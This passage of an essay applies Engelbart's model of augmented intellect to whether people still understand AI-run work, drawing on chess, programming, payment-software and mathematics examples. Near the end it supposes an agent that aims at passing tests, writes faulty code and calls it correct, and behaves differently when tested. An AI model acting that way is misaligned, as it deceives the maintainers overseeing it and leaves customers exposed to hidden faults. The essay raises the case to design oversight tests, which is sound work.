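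The skills the pilots lost belong mostly to Engelbart's executive processes. Pilots using autopilot have few chances to practise them, because the autopilot monitors the flight and chooses the next step. If agents have a similar effect, their users may keep the skills that researchers find easiest to test. For example, a purchasing manager could still compare two quotes but be slow to recognize that a supplier is about to fail.

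The pilots had learned to fly before the automation could weaken their skills, whereas the high-school students were still learning the mathematics. Someone who has lost a skill may recover it with practice, but someone who never formed it would have to learn it from the start. Evidence from experienced doctors is therefore of little use for judging trainees who have always had the software.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

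Engelbart's language consists of concepts and the symbols attached to them, and experiments with AI have so far dealt with these separately. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues published the chess study on which Hewitt and colleagues drew when they proposed new words for machine concepts. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it might have ideas that no player had thought of. The researchers looked for them in several steps:

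1. They compared AlphaZero's internal activations for lines of play it preferred with those for lines it rejected, and searched mathematically for a pattern that separated the two. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They checked whether another AI program could learn the concept from examples, and discarded concepts that it could not.
3. They removed concepts that were already present in human games.
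4. They chose chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and turned them into puzzles.

Four leading grandmasters first tried some of the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

The players had no computer during the final puzzles, so this result reflects their unaided performance. It suggests that people can learn something from a machine's internal concepts, at least if they are among the best in the world at the subject. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. The players may also have developed a general feel for AlphaZero's style without grasping the particular concept behind each puzzle. Chess made the teaching easier, because every concept led to a definite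 move. By contrast, a purchasing agent's idea of a "reliable supplier" might show up only in thousands of small decisions.

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, with no names or explanations for the concepts. Hewitt and colleagues instead taught a language model new words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word let them control the length of its answers, and another made the answers more varied. This shows that a new word can let people control a machine's behaviour, much as Engelbart said a symbol is a handle for a concept. The researchers did not test whether people who knew the words understood the model any better.

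The chess study taught people concepts without using words, while Hewitt and colleagues created new words but did not test them on people. To test language as Engelbart defined it, researchers could give two groups the same AI model, teach one group the new words and their meanings, and compare how well each group predicts the model's answers. Even if the group taught the words did clearly better, that would not establish the neo-Whorfian hypothesis, which concerns changes in a whole culture's language.

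### What the trials support, and why they say little about years

The evidence is best for methodology. In several trials, people with the same assistant learned very different amounts depending on what they asked it to do, and the mathematics trial showed that a tool's design can prevent at least some of the harm. For training, the colonoscopy results conflict, and they concern whether people keep old skills more than whether new instruction works. The evidence on language is promising, but there is very little of it.

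Researchers know least about how well people understand the tool's output, which matters most to anyone who supervises AI. Kosmyna and colleagues tried to measure something similar. They had 54 people write essays with a language model, with a search engine or without help. In the first session, 83% of those with the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai and colleagues consider the study suggestive at most, because a published comment has documented problems with its analysis and reporting. Quoting also tests memory, and a person can understand an argument without remembering its wording.

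None of these studies shows how people and tools will change each other over the years. The programmers' tasks and quiz took about an hour, and the mathematics students had four sessions in one term. The Japanese study lasted three years, but it followed only one kind of software that did one job.

To find out what difference a method makes, researchers have to keep the tool the same, but in co-evolution the tool changes because of how people use it. A trial with a fixed tool can therefore measure one step of co-evolution but cannot show where the steps lead. Over a second year, the Turkish students might have learned that asking for answers hurt their grades and changed their habits, or they might have asked for answers more often. Four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers began by asking questions and were delegating all of the code within 35 minutes.

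Records of real use cover more people and longer periods, but they rarely include a test without the tool. Fan describes an exception, in which Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised ones. This fits a rise in assisted performance and a fall in unaided performance, though other things also changed for students in those years.

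Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do alone, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Such a study could follow the same people through several generations of tools. It would also need to record how they changed their methods, since a stable test score could mean that nothing had changed or that people had adapted just fast enough to keep up.

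## Judging whether people still comprehend an AI-run system

A company whose agents already run part of its business cannot wait several generations of tools for the results of such a study. Engelbart left no method for checking whether people comprehend a system, but he proposed a test for his own research that still works fairly well.

### Engelbart's test for programmers

Most of the nine reasons Engelbart gave for starting with computer programmers concern how easily researchers could study them. A programmer can solve large, realistic problems alone, without much reference material. Programs have an exact form, so a computer can help with them more easily.

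Engelbart expected progress to be obvious without sophisticated measurement. Programmers would get faster at writing a working program to a given specification, or at picking up a complex existing program, understanding it as well as they needed to, and finding its flaws or rebuilding it.

Building a program no longer shows much about whether a person understands it, because an agent can write one from a specification that its user barely understands. Asking for the flaws in an existing program is still a useful test if the person, not an agent, finds them. Otherwise it measures the agent's ability. In practice, people will usually have an agent to help them, but somebody still has to judge whether its diagnosis is correct.

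### A procedure built from the model

The procedure below combines this test with Engelbart's concepts. It is a construction, and he proposed nothing like it himself.

1. **Name the capability and the person who answers for it.** "Running the warehouse" is too broad to test, but "deciding how much to order each week" is not.
2. **Mark each process as human, artifact or composite.**
3. **Locate the executive process.** Find out who plans, selects and supervises at each level, and whose methods they follow. In the contractor model, this means finding out who holds each contract.
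4. **List the decisions that should rest on someone's mental structure,** and name that person.
5. **Test those people.** Ask them to predict what the system will do in a new case, explain something it has done, find faults that someone has planted, repair them, and redirect the system to a new aim.
6. **Trace each failure** to language, artifacts, methodology or training.
7. **Repeat the test as the system changes.**

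The fourth step requires the most judgement, and Engelbart's model doesn't include criteria for it. A decision belongs on the list if a mistake would be expensive, hard to reverse or likely to go unnoticed for a long time. Nobody needs to understand how agents name their temporary files, for example.

Predictions are the easiest part of the test to score, because people can write them down before the system runs. Explanations are harder to score, since someone who repeats an agent's own account of a decision will be wrong whenever that account is unfaithful. Evaluators do better to ask people what would have changed the decision, then make that change in a copy of the system and see whether the decision changes.

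An example in Engelbart's report also suggests how often to repeat the test. Joe, the user in the invented demonstration, spends about five minutes of every hour reviewing how he works. He compares this to a daily review for someone without his equipment, because he does as much in an hour as that person does in a day. By the same reasoning, a team should schedule its next test by how much the system has changed rather than at fixed intervals.

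### A payment program whose tests all pass

Suppose six people maintain an online shop's payment program. (The numbers are invented.) A year ago they wrote 200 changes a month themselves, and now AI agents write 400 a month. The program still passes its automated tests, which run it on prepared cases and compare the results with the right answers.

The head of the team is responsible for keeping payments correct as the shop changes. Writing code and running tests are now artifact processes. Choosing which requests matter most is a human process, and reviewing a change is composite, because a maintainer reads a summary an agent prepared. The executive process is divided between people, who decide which requests come first, and agents, which decide how to carry them out and when a change is finished. The team agrees that a person should understand when the program retries a failed payment,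 when it refuses a refund, and what it stores about customers.

An outsider then plants in a copy of the program 40 faults that the automated tests miss, and gives the maintainers two days to find them without help from agents. They find 18, down from 30 in a similar exercise a year earlier.

If the two sets of faults were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about 1 in 100 such comparisons. The program has also grown, which makes the search harder, so the maintainers may be as skilled as ever but have more to understand. The comparison is still fair, because they are responsible for the program they have now.

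The result matters more than the two scores suggest. Suppose one change in 20 contains a real fault that the automated tests miss, and the maintainers find real faults at the same rate as planted ones:

| Each month | Before the agents | With the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 200 | 400 |
| Faults that the automated tests miss | 10 | 20 |
| Share that the maintainers find | 75% | 45% |
| Faults found | 7.5 | 9 |
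| Faults left in the program | 2.5 | 11 |

The maintainers now find more faults than before, but the number left in the program has more than quadrupled. A manager who counts only the faults they find would think reviewing had improved.

To find out why the maintainers missed the 22 faults, the outsider has them search again, adding help in a fixed order. They first get an explanation of the agents' terms, then a better display, then a better way of searching. The outsider attributes any remaining misses to a lack of training.

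| Part | Missed faults | What went wrong | Remedy | Total found with this remedy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | Agents call a payment "settled" when the bank has only promised it | Agree on terms and make the agents use them | 23 |
| Artifacts | 6 | The display lists changed lines but not what depends on them | Show the purpose and effects of each change | 24 |
| Methodology | 7 | Maintainers read one file at a time | Follow a single payment from start to finish | 25 |
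| Training | 4 | Nobody has repaired the refund code since agents rewrote it | Practise repairs regularly without agents | 22 |

No single remedy would bring the team back to 30. The new display and the new way of searching would together bring it to 31, if both worked perfectly. These figures depend on the order in which the maintainers received help, because a fault that either a clearer term or a better display would have revealed counts under language. The team could check this by giving half of them help in a different order.

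Agreeing on terms could help the next morning, but only with faults that the old terms had hidden. Practice would take months, but the maintainers would still benefit from it if the display broke down.

The shop could also reduce the damage without improving anyone's comprehension. Cutting the agents' output back to 200 changes a month would halve the faults left in the program, to 5.5. Having agents write more automated tests would protect the shop against the kinds of fault somebody had thought of, but the maintainers would be no better prepared for a new kind.

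### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Software engineers have begun to describe this problem as a form of debt. They already use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that messy code creates later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two more kinds. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. Intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI agents can consult.

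Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, saw both kinds in an entrepreneurship course. One student team had moved quickly with its product, but by the eighth week even simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

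In Engelbart's terms, cognitive debt is a deficiency in people's mental structures, and intent debt is a missing symbol structure. To reduce cognitive debt, Storey recommends that developers explain to one another code they did not write, review failures together, and sometimes have an agent rebuild a feature in a new way. To reduce intent debt, she recommends recording what the team decided, why, and what it chose not to do. Teams should write these records when they make the decisions, because the reasons are hard and sometimes impossible to recover later.

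In 1962, Engelbart similarly suggested that programmers might add descriptive cues that did nothing when a program ran but let a computer answer questions about it.

A team can have one kind of debt without the other. Long-serving maintainers may know exactly why the shop delays certain refunds but never have written it down. Storey's *The Missing Stop Sign* (2026) compares written intent to road signs, which matter most to drivers from out of town. Even with accurate signs, people can get lost once the road network has grown too complex.

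According to Storey's *Cognitive debt* (2026), an early blog post on the subject, warning signs of cognitive debt include developers who are reluctant to change the program, changes with surprising results, and newcomers who cannot get up to speed. The debt tends not to show up as failing software. These signs are useful, but a team may notice them only when it is already in trouble. People's own impressions are also a poor guide. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI output with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong. This is a good reason to test maintainers with planted faults instead of asking them whether they understand the program.

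Storey bases her account mainly on her own observations and other people's research, and she does not measure how fast cognitive debt builds up. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a finding that people who worked with an autonomous agent reported understanding its work less well than people who used other AI tools did.

Her most controversial advice is to "resist the automation of understanding". If agents write the explanations as well as the code, she argues, a team can appear to understand a program that nobody has thought through. The warning is reasonable, but a rule against AI explanations would go too far. Some of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial learned a lot by questioning an assistant about its code. A team needs to know whether reading an explanation makes people better at predicting what the program will do and repairing it.

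### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the payment team's problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and flight decks. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator with whatever they can't work out how to automate. Much of the remaining work is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events. Taking over requires skill and a current picture of the process, and people get both by doing the work.

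Operators therefore need more skill than before but have fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of her day had learned the work by hand, an advantage later generations would lack. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

Research on pilots partly supports Bainbridge's argument. Margondai and colleagues report that cockpit automation increases mind-wandering and weakens pilots' ability to diagnose failures. But pilots' manual skills held up better than the argument would suggest.

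Bainbridge's paper predicts the payment team's decline, whereas Engelbart's model only allows for it. Engelbart expected better tools to improve comprehension and gave little thought to how a tool that works well might reduce it. Bainbridge also proposed remedies, including better displays, regular manual control and practice on simulators, which already cover the artifacts and training parts of Engelbart's model.

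H-LAM/T adds language, which caused fewer problems in Bainbridge's control rooms because engineers had defined the temperatures and pressures on the dials and operators knew what the words meant. An agent that calls a promised payment "settled" can mislead even an alert, well-trained maintainer. The capability hierarchy also helps show where comprehension has failed. Bainbridge's operator either monitors the process or takes it over. A maintainer may understand what the shop needs and how single lines of code work but not know how the agents divide a job into parts, which more practice at writing code would not teach them.

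### Mathematics after October 2026

Automated tests check only some of the cases a payment program may have to handle. In mathematics, a computer can verify that a result is correct in every case, which makes it easier to see what understanding people may still lack.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and that the release covered 372 of them. By OpenAI's count, the model solved 63% of these fully and special cases of another 27%. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

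A successful Lean check shows that the statement in the code is true, but somebody still has to read the statement. Xena, a blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

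Among about 290 of OpenAI's results with Lean code, Buzzard found some 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers offers a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. So even a reader who only wants to know *that* a particular theorem is true must understand what it says, though not its proof.

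Knowing *why* it is true takes much more. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, finding solutions even slightly better than those from a standard method is very hard. The proof came with a Lean certificate. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and asked an AI model, Astra, to state two of its claims clearly, which Astra did by combining passages from all over the text. She could identify the central idea, a strange new kind of code built recursively, but still suspected that a more natural proof exists.

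A mathematician who comprehends this proof could explain why the new code works, spot a deliberately inserted false step, and predict whether the method would solve a related problem. The first two abilities resemble the tests for the payment team. The third corresponds to redirecting a system and provides much of the practical value. Aaronson expects mathematicians who understood the ideas in all the papers could use them to do many new things.

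Some mathematicians recognized parts of the proofs almost at once. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that the solutions to two very different problems use one of his favourite techniques, which he had used in a recent paper. Specialists can therefore use concepts they already know to start understanding some of the work.

Others use AI to help them read AI output. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) says he gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks them to find what is wrong with it. He then reads it critically himself, because agreement between models doesn't settle whether it is right. In H-LAM/T terms, the search for faults is a composite process, and he keeps the executive role.

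Readers know little about how the model found its proofs. Leech and colleagues report that only ten proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, mathematicians can't see which approaches failed before the model found a proof, a gap much like Storey's intent debt. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to improve the explanations and citations in future releases.

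Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that human understanding matters even if the theorems are true. People who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they cannot simply request the answers they want. This argument is persuasive as long as people choose the questions, but less so if AI models come to choose them too. Aaronson mentions the possibility of leaving both the understanding and the application of the ideas to AI. The argument for human understanding would then depend more on the value people place on understanding for its own sake, which Cohn also mentions.

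Partial understanding is not new to mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the original work covered tens of thousands of pages and no human had fully understood all of it. Mathematicians relied on the theorem anyway. In November, the company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of it and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. But human authors had written each part of the original work and could presumably explain it, so the understanding was spread among many people. When an AI model writes a proof, there may at first be nobody who can explain its parts.

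The delay is less dangerous in mathematics than in the payment program, because a proved theorem stays true while people take years to understand it and needs no urgent repair. The greater risk may be to training, since graduate students have traditionally learned by working on open problems. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that experts expect students to feel the upheaval most.

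### Objections to the model as a yardstick

H-LAM/T has no unit of measurement, so nobody can say that one company has 60 units of comprehension and another has 40. Engelbart conceded much of this when he wrote that no existing theory was adequate by itself for evaluating the performance of the whole system, and that improving it would require experiments. One such experiment is to plant faults and count how many the team finds. A score of 18 out of 40 is useful mainly when compared with the same team's earlier scores, for example if it used to find 30. Whether 18 is good enough depends on the harm the missed faults would do, which the team has to estimate separately.

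The model's focus on one person is harder to defend. Storey points out that software development has never required anyone to understand an entire system, only that a team's members understand enough between them. In the 1962 report, a fictional character named Joe says that three people with his equipment are perhaps ten times as effective as three without it, and he expects the equipment to affect groups more than individuals. But these results are invented, and the model's definition of the system still includes only one human.

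The procedure can partly make up for this if testers record who finds which fault, because teams with identical individual scores can find very different numbers of faults together. Suppose three maintainers on another team each find 18 of 40 faults when working alone. Together they find only 18 if they all find the same ones, but about 33 on average (1 − 0.55³ = 83%) if their successes are independent. The procedure still doesn't record whether a manager rewards quick approvals or a law requires inspections, although either could matter more than the display.

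More seriously, the model has no place for an artifact with aims of its own. Engelbart's contractors may need supervision, but they all want to finish the job he gave them. If training had led an agent to aim at passing tests instead of handling payments correctly, it might write faulty code that passed every test and describe it as correct. The procedure would probably classify the maintainers' failure as a display problem, and a clearer display of the same misleading description would make matters worse.

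Testers can look for such aims by creating cases where passing the tests and handling payments correctly require different actions, then asking maintainers to predict what the agent will do. This works only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does at other times, so a company also needs safeguards that don't depend on understanding the agent. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines of AI-written code in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, because the code could in theory have deleted his files. H-LAM/T doesn't explain why that precaution would be needed.

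Finally, people may understand a system and still be unable to change it. A maintainer who finds a fault in the refund code may not have permission to stop the agents from releasing it. Someone outside the company may lack the means to inspect it. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's proof, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a much larger machine.

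Asking people to repair faults as well as find them covers part of this problem, as long as they use their real permissions and work to a realistic deadline. If the maintainers can explain a fault but need two days to get approval for the repair, while the agents release new code every hour, the shop needs to change its rules, and more training would not help. If the maintainers can stop the agents at once but cannot say what went wrong, the shop may have to keep its payments switched off until they find out.
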